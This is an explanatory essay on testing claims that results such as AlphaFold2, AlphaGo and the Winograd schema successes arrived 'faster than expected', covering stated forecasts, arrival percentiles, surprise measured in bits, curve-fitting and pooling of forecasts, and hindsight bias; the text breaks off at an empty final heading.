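# How to judge whether a single result came faster than experts predicted

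## What "faster than expected" claims

People who say that a result came "faster than expected" are comparing the date it was achieved with the date by which somebody had expected it. The phrase is common in reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, where readers tend to take an early result as a sign that a field is speeding up or that its experts cannot see far ahead. Testing the claim takes some work because the expected date is usually missing.

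The barest claims that a result came faster than expected cite no specific prediction. On 30 November 2020 DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaFold2 could work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as laboratory methods. In the announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, wrote that the advance had occurred "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He did not name these people or give the date they would have predicted, and "would have" leaves open whether any of them had ever made a prediction.

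### The parts of the claim

A testable claim that a result came faster than expected has three parts: the result, an expectation that named people held at a known date, and a measure of the gap between the two. AlphaFold2 is a useful example because Mohammed AlQuraishi, an expert who builds programs that predict protein shapes, had put an expectation in writing. He was writing about CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give roughly the percentage of a protein that a group got right.

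AlQuraishi wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) just after the first AlphaFold won the contest's hardest category, proteins with unfamiliar folds. He thought the average score in that category might reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years, if the trend continued, but he saw no real reason to believe it would without new conceptual breakthroughs. AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 87 in the category after two years, about two years earlier than this forecast. The comparison is rough because AlQuraishi had forecast a mean.

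The size of the gap depends on which expectation and which result are compared. In the journal version of the post, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), the expected four years became about five, which makes AlphaFold2 more than three years early. The gap also changes if the result is getting nearly every detail right, which takes a score above 90, rather than getting the overall shape right. AlphaFold2's median score over all the proteins was 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalled thinking in 2018 that such accuracy would take another ten years, which would make the result about eight years early. But he had never written that expectation down, and he reported it when he already knew the outcome, which is when people's memories of what they expected are least reliable.

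Measured against a later expectation, AlphaFold2 was not early at all. A few days before AlQuraishi saw the final score, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he guessed a median of around 80. AlphaFold2 scored twelve points higher than that. The gap can be almost any size if other people are counted as the experts. *Has the problem of protein folding been solved*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True from 1 December 2020, put the expected wait at ten years or more without saying who expected it.

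Of these figures, the two years deserve the most weight because anyone can look up the post. Some people on Twitter quoted it as a prediction come true, but AlQuraishi answered that he had most certainly been wrong, because he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022 and AlphaFold2 reached 1.6, about the width of an atom, in 2020.

### What a forecast contains

A stated forecast is a prediction that somebody wrote down before the event, with a date, a question and preferably a probability. Famous predictions tend to lack one of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, collected several in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright, talking to his brother in 1901, put powered flight fifty years off, and two years later the pair of them flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction;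 he oversaw the first one three years afterwards. Wright gave a number of years and no probability, so nobody can tell whether he thought two years out of the question or merely unlikely. Fermi gave a probability and no timetable for the remaining 10%. (Yudkowsky picked both cases to make a point about failure. He grants that people also said "decades" when it really was decades.)

A forecaster can do better by spreading probability over the years. Suppose she gives a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 25% by 2031, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050, and leaves the remaining 25% for later dates and for never. These figures form a probability distribution over years. Her median year is 2036, the year by which she thinks the machine is as likely as not to exist.

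Now suppose an engineer switches the machine on in 2031. A newspaper could truthfully report that it came five years before the expert's median year, even though she had given a 25% chance that it would come by then. A second forecaster with the same median year might have given only a 1% chance, and the 2031 arrival would be much more surprising given his forecast. The arrival percentile is the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by the date it actually happened.

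Surveys collect forecasts in pieces like this. AI Impacts, a group that polls machine-learning researchers, asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a given chance of existing. It also asked about the subject in three ways, because it suspected that a question's framing would affect the answers.

Wording also matters when deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The written conditions for deciding this are called resolution criteria. AlQuraishi lists five problems that people call "protein folding", from the shape of a single segment of a protein to the path by which the chain folds. He thought AlphaFold2 had solved structure prediction for ordinary single chains when related sequences were available, but not the folding process itself, and he would not guess whether solving that would take 5 years or 100. Two people who had bet on "protein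 folding solved by 2035" could therefore have disagreed in December 2020 about who had won.

The last term is the baseline, the expectation you compare a result with. It can be a stated forecast, a continued trend or no change. For example, the first AlphaFold improved on earlier scores by about 1.8 times the average gain per contest in recent contests, but the same improvement looks enormous compared with the decade of near-stagnation before those contests.

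### Impressiveness and surprise

Impressiveness is how difficult or valuable people judge an achievement to be, regardless of what anyone expected. Surprise here means how unlikely a forecaster had said the result was, so it depends on who made the forecast and when.

A result can be impressive, surprising, both or neither. If a manufacturer's roadmap promises a much larger quantum computer in three years and the manufacturer delivers it on time, the result is impressive but doesn't surprise anyone who trusted the roadmap. If a government department finishes its payroll upgrade in December after its own auditors gave that a 2% chance, the result is surprising but not impressive. A program's proof of a century-old conjecture is both if forecasters had given it a 2% chance of coming that year, while a new phone with a slightly better camera than last year's is neither.

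Importance and speed are both different from surprise. A result's importance depends on what follows from it, and a field's speed is how much progress it makes in a year. A field can move very fast without surprising anyone if forecasters expected it to. Press attention is a poor measure of importance, speed or surprise. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that accuracy had improved about as much at the previous contest as it did with the first AlphaFold, but the earlier gain made few if any headlines.

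"Surprise" has other technical meanings. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical ones, and the sense used here is closest to the group they call prediction surprise, a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Psychologists also study the feeling of surprise. According to *Surprise* (2013), people feel surprised in proportion to the mental work of explaining an event. For example, someone who comes home to find the walls a different colour is less surprised if friends have been smirking for weeks, since a prank would explain it. On that account, a researcher who reads up on a new method may soon stop being surprised by what it achieved, even though her forecast from the year before is still just as wrong.

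### Why difficulty is a poor guide

People are tempted to judge how impressive a result is instead of how surprising it is, because they can do that on the day by looking at the result. To judge surprise, they have to search old surveys and blog posts for predictions, and they may find none. The two also seem connected because of an assumption people seldom spell out, that if a task is very hard for people, machines must have been a long way from doing it.

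The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic reason for doubting this in 1988, when he observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests but struggled to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Many AI researchers have since turned his observation into a rule, called Moravec's paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa.

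The reversed rule may be no better. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web. They ignore the thousands of tasks that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) and the many that are hard for both (picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts). Leaving out those two groups makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look inversely related, whether or not they are across tasks in general. Narayanan has not drawn a fair sample of tasks either, so his essay is a reason to distrust any such rule, not evidence for a new one. His most telling example is computer vision, which people cited in support of the paradox until machines abruptly got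 better at recognising objects around 2012.

The tasks that are hard for people still differ from those that are hard for machines. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, April 2026) describes Harvard research in which AI systems often failed when they had to weigh many interacting factors at once, even on tasks that people find relatively simple.

Yudkowsky also describes a selection effect. Nobody knows beforehand how much thought a task demands, or how easily a programmer can avoid the need for it, so the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. On his reading, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mostly that narrow techniques suffice for chess, and much less about progress towards general intelligence. If he is right, even a result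 that truly surprised its forecasters may show that they misjudged the task and be only weak evidence about the pace of the field.

### A question for a panel

Yudkowsky also describes a question that requires experts to separate difficulty from probability. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the full range of human abilities) was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could manage within two years.

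After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than before. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Guessing gives 50%. Programs had recently scored between 50 and 60%, and one panellist felt quite confident that no technique would get them to 80 or 90% in two years.

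An answer of this sort commits a person to a feat, a deadline and a high degree of confidence, and other people can check it soon. The words "least impressive" matter most, because an expert who names something spectacular, such as a machine that runs a hospital unaided, is very unlikely to be proved wrong. To name the least impressive feat still out of reach, the expert has to judge the limits of what is possible, and how hard a task sounds is not a reliable guide to that.

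Yudkowsky, who asked the question and is the source of this anecdote, took the silence to mean that the panelists were confident about the distant future without having a working model of progress. But they may have stayed silent because they didn't want to be wrong in public. Yudkowsky mentions that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was present and might have set his lab to work on anything they named.

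The forecast about Winograd schemas narrowly held for its two years, but it would have been wrong over three. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that about one year remained. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) date the first score of 72.5% to May 2019 and a score of 90.1% to November 2019. They describe the May 2019 system as the first to do much better than chance, though Yudkowsky cites a paper from within weeks of the panel that reported up to 70% and is absent from their timeline.

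The success also meant less than people had once assumed. Kocijan and colleagues, who include creators of the challenge, conclude that a program can solve the schemas without common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, the author and cognitive scientist, had warned of this in a February 2011 email.

### The checks, in order

1. Establish the result. What did the system do, on which test, and has anyone besides its makers confirmed it?
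2. Find the expectation. A named person or a survey must have recorded it before the result, with a date by which the thing would happen. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably crack the Winograd challenge, and one did, but since he gave no date the success was neither early nor late. If the search finds no dated forecast, the claim stops here, as Ramakrishnan's "decades" does.
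3. Fix the forecast date, meaning the day on which the forecaster made the forecast and not the day of publication. Then look for anything newer from the same people, who may have changed their minds.
4. Look up the probability that they gave to the event by the day it happened. Where they left only a median year or a bare "ten years", the most that anyone can report is a distance in years.
5. Compare the result with the resolution criteria as the forecaster worded them: same category, same measure, same threshold.
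6. Measure the distance, and name the baseline and the unit. Years, points on a test and probabilities can give very different impressions of one event.
7. Ask who picked this forecast, and out of how many. Anyone who knows the outcome can find a forecaster who was badly wrong. The forecasts that came true belong in the count as well, and so do those whose dates went by with nothing to show.

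## Measuring surprise against a stated forecast

F(t) is the probability a forecaster gave to an event happening by date t. If the event happens on date t, F(t) is her arrival percentile, which measures how surprising the result was given her forecast.

Low percentages are hard to compare by eye, so statisticians often convert them into bits. The surprise in bits is −log₂ F(t), which is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally unlikely. An arrival percentile of 50% is 1 bit, 10% is 3.3 bits and 2% is 5.6 bits. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend this scale to medical researchers. They note that 90% and 99.99% differ by a small fraction of a coin toss, while 10% and 0.01% differ by ten tosses. The 5% threshold that many journals treat as the mark of a real finding is 4.3 bits, which is only slightly more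 surprising than four heads in a row.

The scale has no built-in threshold for "very surprising". *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) explains that the scale only compares a result with something familiar, a run of heads in coin tosses, and that readers have to decide for themselves how many heads in a row would make them suspect the coin.

A good forecaster doesn't score zero, either. If she is calibrated, her arrival percentiles will be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many events, a property that Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, use to check forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, give the average surprise for evenly spread percentiles as 1.44 bits. So a result that carries one or two bits is ordinary. (All this concerns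 early arrivals. For an event that comes late, the relevant probability is 1 − F(t), the chance she gave to its taking at least that long.)

### Eleven years early, twice

Suppose that in 2025 Ana and Ben each forecast when an event will happen, and both give a median year of 2040. Ana puts a 10% chance on it happening by 2028, while Ben puts a 10% chance on it happening by 2036. If the event happens in 2029, a reporter can truthfully write that it came eleven years before either forecaster's median.

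Ana's 10% mark had passed a year before the result arrived. If we draw a straight line from 10% in 2028 to 50% in 2040, her probability rises by about 3.3 points a year, which gives her an arrival percentile of 13% and a surprise of 2.9 bits, about the same as getting three heads in a row. Ben's 10% mark was still seven years away. A straight line from zero in 2025 to 10% in 2036 gives him an arrival percentile of 3.6% and a surprise of 4.8 bits. This probably understates his surprise, because he put 40% of his probability in the four years before 2040, and someone that sure of his dates is unlikely to have spread the first 10% evenly back to 2025.

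Ben should be more surprised than Ana, and their stated points are enough to show this without fitting a curve. Ben's points put his arrival percentile below 10%, so his surprise is above 3.3 bits. Ana's percentile is between 10% and 50%, so her surprise is between 1 and 3.3 bits.

### Drawing the curve

An exact figure requires a curve because forecasters state only two or three points. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, set the usual method. It fitted a gamma distribution, which is lopsided and has one parameter for shape and one for scale, to each respondent's answers. The fit minimized the total squared difference between the distribution's probabilities and the stated ones.

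A curve can pass exactly through two stated points, but the choice of curve still matters a lot. The table gives the probability of the event by 2029 for Ana and Ben, using straight lines, a gamma curve and a Weibull curve (which engineers use to model the time until a part fails).

| Curve through the stated points | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 13% (2.9 bits) | 3.6% (4.8 bits) |
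| Weibull | 14% (2.9 bits) | 0.02% (12 bits) |
| Gamma | 14% (2.9 bits) | 0.0001% (20 bits) |

Ana's figure hardly changes, because the event came a year after a date for which she had stated a probability. Ben's ranges from about one in 28 to about one in a million. He gave no forecast for the years before 2036, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of curve.

Additional points help only if they lie in the early tail. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) describes an expert who gives a median and two quartiles. A normal curve and a Cauchy curve, which has much fatter tails, both fit all three points. But the normal curve gives a 0.35% chance of a result at least four times as far below the median as the lower quartile, while the Cauchy curve gives a 7.8% chance.

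A third point is also a problem for the gamma distribution, because two parameters generally can't match three numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the fits for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found most of them acceptable. The poor fits tended to pass close to two of the points and miss the third badly, and the missed point was always the 10% or 90% point, never the median. The 10% point is the one that matters for judging whether a result came early. At the 90% point, one respondent's forecast was 150 years after the survey, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98% by then.

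Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through every stated point, and the result for the whole group barely changed. That is reassuring for surveys, but a single person's forecast has no other respondents to average out a bad fit. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey, also used more flexible curves, although its pre-analysis plan had specified gamma curves.

A gamma curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) points out, so it misrepresents anyone who leaves some probability for never. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) reports that calibration studies tend to find that people perform worse when asked for more extreme points of a distribution. A figure like "one in a million" for Ben therefore depends on a part of the curve that he didn't supply and probably couldn't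 have judged well. It is better to report only what he said, which was less than 10%, or more than 3.3 bits of surprise.

### By 2029 or in 2029

The arrival percentile is the probability of the event *by* a date, not *on* that date. Say Carla gives 5% to each of the twenty years from 2026 to 2045. Whichever year the event comes, she gave that year 5%, which is 4.3 bits of surprise. If she had divided the same forecast into months, she would have given the right month 0.4%, or 7.9 bits. By this measure, the event would look very surprising even if it came in 2035, exactly at her median.

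The arrival percentile avoids this by also counting all the earlier dates. Carla's percentile is 5% if the event comes in 2026 and 50% if it comes in 2035. We include earlier dates because we are testing the claim that the result came early, and any of those dates would have supported it more strongly.

Scoring rules, the formulas that forecasting sites use to grade their users, often use the probability at the date itself. Any exact moment has zero probability, so for questions about dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the density, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at the moment the event happened, according to its *Scores FAQ*. It adds a small constant to every curve so that nobody's score is infinitely bad. As Bosse and colleagues note, this kind of score ignores the rest of the curve, while the continuous ranked probability score uses all of it. A bad score on either can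 mean that the event came much earlier or much later than forecast. Metaculus also averages each user's score over the whole time the question was open, which makes it even harder to tell from the final score how surprising the event was on the day.

### When the forecaster is a group

People usually say that "experts" were surprised, so we need a way to combine several forecasts. Suppose an event happens in 2029. Five forecasters had predicted it with median years of 2028, 2031, 2045, 2050 and 2060, and had given it a 60%, 40%, 3%, 2% and 1% chance of happening by then.

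- The middle one of the five median years is 2045, so the event came sixteen years early.
- The average of the five probabilities is 21%, so the pooled forecast was surprised by 2.2 bits, barely more than two heads in a row.
- Three of the five had given the event 3% or less.

All of these are correct, and a writer who wants a particular headline can pick one. The average is high because the two boldest forecasters contribute nearly all of it. Adamczewski illustrates how little sceptics affect an average with two forecasts, 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops tenfold to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, another way of pooling forecasts, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But it gives a lot of weight to extreme answers, and it fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many in the survey did.

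Another way to pool forecasts is to average the years instead of the probabilities. Suppose one forecaster's curve is centred on 2030 and the other's on 2050, both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of three years, and the event comes in 2030. Averaging the probabilities gives a 25% chance of the event by 2030, or 2 bits of surprise, because one forecaster gave it 50% and the other almost zero. If we instead take the year at which each forecaster reaches 10%, 20% and so on, and average those years, we get a single bell curve centred on 2040, which matches neither forecaster's view. That curve gives the event a chance of about 0.04% by 2030, or 11 bits. Both methods give a median year of 2040.

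*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes the same effect in general terms. It reports that averaging the years (or whatever quantity is forecast) tends to produce a sharper, more confident distribution than averaging the probabilities, which preserves the disagreement. In survey data, a few enormous answers can also distort the mean. When Adamczewski's respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become as likely as not, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was 784,000.

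A group's median year tends to be fairly stable across methods, but its early tail, which a claim about surprise relies on, tends to be much less stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* found this in a 2019 survey, where two methods of pooling gave nearly the same 50% year but one curve was steeper.

For this reason I would give the most weight to the spread of individual answers, where they are available.

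Adamczewski recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of experts' forecasts. On his reading of the 2023 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048. A quarter of the experts gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%. If it happened in 2048, the first group would have seen something they considered at most roughly as likely as seven heads in a row, while the second would have expected it.

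### Which day's forecast

If a forecaster keeps revising her forecast, how much an event surprises her can depend heavily on which version we use. Suppose that in 2025 she gives an event a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2029. A year later she says 10%, then 20%, then 40%, and at the start of 2029 she says 80%. The event happens that autumn. The surprise is 4.3 bits measured against her first forecast and 0.3 bits against her last. The difference is four bits because she doubled the probability four times, and each doubling reduced the surprise by one bit.

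The right forecast depends on the claim. "Experts did not see this coming five years ago" should be checked against the 2025 figure, and "the announcement stunned experts" against the latest one. For AlphaFold2, AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast suits the first kind of claim, and his guess a few days before he saw its score suits the second.

Revisions that all go in one direction can also be a sign that a forecaster isn't using all her information. If she can predict today that she will raise her probability next year, she already has a reason to raise it now. If she uses all her information, her revisions should be unpredictable, with increases and decreases balancing out on average. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) tested this on about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982, and concluded that the forecasters took in news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike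 of large, sudden changes. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters overreact to news rather than adjust too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, studied more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. They compared how much each person's probabilities moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed, which should be equal on average if people update rationally. The probabilities moved about 20% too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence,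 which may explain part of the conflict. If that holds for technology, forecasters would be slowest to adjust after a real breakthrough, though none of these studies tested it there.

Studying only events that happened can also make a rational forecaster look slow. For example, her probability might either double or drop to zero each year, with equal chances. One time in sixteen, it rises from 5% to 80% in four years, and the event then happens four times in five. Anyone who looks only at the cases where the event happened will find that all her revisions went up, and may conclude that she was slow. A fair test would also include the cases in which her probability dropped to zero. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of very small revisions can never prove a forecaster irrational, however steadily it drifts.

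### What one event can prove

An event that a forecaster gave a 5% chance cannot refute her forecast, because if she is calibrated, such events happen one time in twenty. It can shift the odds that she was mistaken rather than unlucky, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an event on one view divided by its probability on another. If a forecaster gave the event 5% and a rival gave it 40%, the ratio when it happens is 8 in the rival's favour. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A reader who had thought the rival's view a quarter as credible as the forecaster's should now think it twice as credible. A reader who had started at one to forty should move only to one to five, and so should still find the forecaster's view more credible.

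The ratio needs a rival with a stated probability. For an event given 5% it cannot exceed 20, which takes a rival who was certain that the event would happen in time. People seldom hold such a view beforehand, but it is easy to make one up afterwards. Greenland and Rafi give lower limits for ordinary statistical tests, where the 5% is likewise the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The most that such a result can do is multiply the odds against the hypothesis by 6.83 in a standard test of one quantity, and by only 2.46 under strong restrictions on the alternatives. These limits don't carry over exactly to forecasts of dates, but they are a reason to expect a modest shift from one early result. (Several early results can shift the odds further, if they are independent of one another.)

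If a rival forecaster gave the event a 40% chance of happening by 2029, its occurrence favors the rival's forecast over Ana's 13% by a factor of about 3. It favors the rival's forecast over Ben's, which was less than 10%, by a factor of more than 4. If we took the gamma curve literally, that second factor would be more than 300,000, and a single event would seem to rule out Ben's forecast because of a probability he never stated.

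## What people say afterwards: reactions, memories and the case of Go

When nobody can find a stated forecast, writers who want to show that a result came early often quote an expert who was astonished by it or who remembers expecting a longer wait. These experts already know the outcome, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s how such knowledge affects people's memories of what they expected. The psychologists' experiments give good reason to distrust this testimony, which can err in either direction.

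### Experiments on hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate, once an outcome is known, how foreseeable it was or how likely one had thought it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of an obscure war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of these endings had happened, so most of them were misinformed. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been, given the account.

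Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a peace settlement, the average was 12% among students who had read no ending and 27% among those who believed there had been one. If one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, believing the British had won cut the surprise of their victory from 1.6 bits to 0.8. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still rated it too likely, so asking an expert to set aside what she now knows is a weak safeguard.

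Unlike those students, the participants in Fischhoff and Beyth's *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) had made forecasts of their own. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for about fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities and to say which of the events they thought had happened. Most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened, and after three to six months more than four in five did. The researchers could show this only because they had kept the original answers.

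Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. An earlier meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) also found a small effect, which varied with people's familiarity with the task.

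In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's classic second experiment and found the bias again. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and analysis in advance. The average effect among the 890 participants was 0.60 standard deviations. The researchers then told other people the replication's result and asked how predictable it was, and these people showed hindsight bias too.

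### When the outcome is a shock

An expert's astonishment at a result may not mean that they had given it a very low probability beforehand. These results would support that inference if hindsight bias also made people think they had half expected shocking outcomes, because the expert would then be astonished despite the bias. But some studies suggest that the bias behaves differently for shocking outcomes.

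In *"I Could Never Have Expected It to Happen"*, Mazursky and Ofir (1990) reported that very surprising outcomes can reverse hindsight bias, so that people looking back rate the outcome as less likely than people did looking forward. Ofir and Mazursky (1997) found the reversal again. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, proposes that surprise makes people look for reasons why an event happened. If they find good ones, the event comes to seem inevitable and they show the usual bias. If they find none, they stay surprised, and the bias shrinks or reverses.

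The evidence is mixed. Schkade and Kilbourne (1991) found more hindsight bias, not less, when an outcome contradicted people's expectations. Pezzo's account might reconcile the findings, since people can easily explain some unexpected outcomes once they hear of them. But that makes it hard to predict which way a particular expert's memory will err.

Self-interest may also affect what people say afterwards. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that workers who had lost their jobs in layoffs at a factory called the layoffs less foreseeable than other local people did. Nobody had asked either group beforehand, so their expectations may really have differed. But a worker who says that nobody could have seen the layoffs coming also avoids having to explain why he hadn't prepared. An expert whose published doubts have just been proved wrong has a similar reason to call the result unforeseeable, while a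 colleague who wants to look shrewd has a reason to say she expected it.

An expert's astonishment is evidence that the result didn't fit his picture of the field on the day he heard about it. It doesn't show how likely he had thought the result was, or what he would have said two years earlier. An explanation he reads the following week may also change his memory of what he thought back then.

### Ten years early at Go

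In the board game Go, two players compete to surround territory on a 19-by-19 grid. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

DeepMind itself made the claim about timing when it announced the first win in January 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted such a win would take at least another ten years. By the week of the match with Lee, this claim was common knowledge. CNRS News, published by the French national research centre, reported in *Human vs Machine* that people in AI had not expected such progress for another ten years or so.

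The best-known forecast behind the claim comes from one man, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Alan Levinovitz reported it in *The Mystery of Go*, published in Wired in May 2014. In Tokyo, Levinovitz had watched Crazy Stone beat a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. He asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. Coulom said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions.

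That is a real forecast, with a name and a date, but it's a good deal weaker than the claim. Coulom's "maybe" had become "at least", and one reluctant programmer had become "experts". The period had also started again from the beginning, since ten years from the interview ends in 2024 and "another ten" from DeepMind's announcement ends in 2026. (DeepMind may have had other people in mind too.)

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, examined the claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match with Lee. He wrote that he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect experts' opinions on the future of computer Go. He and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that specialists at a meeting a year or so earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google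 or a similar company could speed up progress. In 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

Some of this rebuttal has the same weakness as the claim, because Brundage's report of Bowling's answer and Champandard's account of the mood of the meeting both came after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. But posts on Twitter are dated, and so is the forecast by the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years.

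Like Coulom, David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, was pessimistic. He wrote in the HuffPost UK article *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling anyone who would listen that programs would reach world-champion level at Go in about 2035.

| Forecaster | Expected date | Known from | AlphaGo's win over Lee, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2015 | His own forecast of 2011 | Up to a year late |
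| Bowling | 2020 at the latest | Brundage's memory of a conversation | Within the range |
| Coulom | About 2024 | An interview published in 2014 | About eight years early |
| Levy | About 2035 | His own memory | About nineteen years early |

The four were answering slightly different questions. Coulom was asked about a win without a head start, which AlphaGo had arguably already achieved against Fan Hui, while Levy meant the level of a world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Using that win as the test adds about fourteen months to every arrival time in the table.

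Levy's case is also odd because he conceded in February 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten only the European champion and his forecast about world champions was still open. He turned out to be right, but his early concession shows how readily people treat an impressive result as the one they had forecast. The reasons for his forecast are more useful than its date. Strong players often can't say why a move is good, so he had thought programmers would have nothing to build on. AlphaGo got round the problem by learning from positions in masters' games. Levy put his mistake down to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would take up Go.

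### Hardware, effort and the trend

Predicting when something will be achieved involves guessing how much effort people will put into it. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, when one or two was more usual for a Go program. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier program had used. According to Brundage, the smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional level.

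Brundage concludes that much of the jump came from resources and that the advance in methods was smaller than it looked. He had already proposed ways to account for hardware and human effort in *Modeling progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015), before DeepMind announced anything. The timing matters because such adjustments are easy to invent afterwards for any result one wants to play down. Adjusting for resources doesn't make Coulom's forecast correct, because he was asked when a program would win, and that depended partly on whether a rich company would take an interest. But it does suggest that he may have misjudged how much effort would go into the problem more than how hard the problem was.

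The trend in the strength of Go programs is harder to interpret. Progress slowed for some years after Yamashita drew his trend line, then picked up sharply in the weeks before the announcement, when programs such as Facebook's darkforest began to use neural networks. Brundage accepts that AlphaGo, judged by its reported strength, may have come a few years ahead of schedule. He also says he had not looked closely at what forecasters would have predicted by extending the trend at different times. The early data are also poor. AI Impacts cites a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that older programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

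In 2014 a leading programmer said a win at Go was "maybe ten years" away, and a program won in less than two. Brundage agrees that the win surprised some experts. No survey supports the stronger claim that experts as a group expected to wait until the mid-2020s, and at least one published forecast contradicts it.

The match with Lee was also much less surprising to anyone who had followed the news since January. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but Brundage extended DeepMind's figures on hardware and playing strength and found that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level. On the eve of the match, he wrote that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. He gave no percentage, but anyone can check which way he leaned and when.

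### People who say they never doubted it

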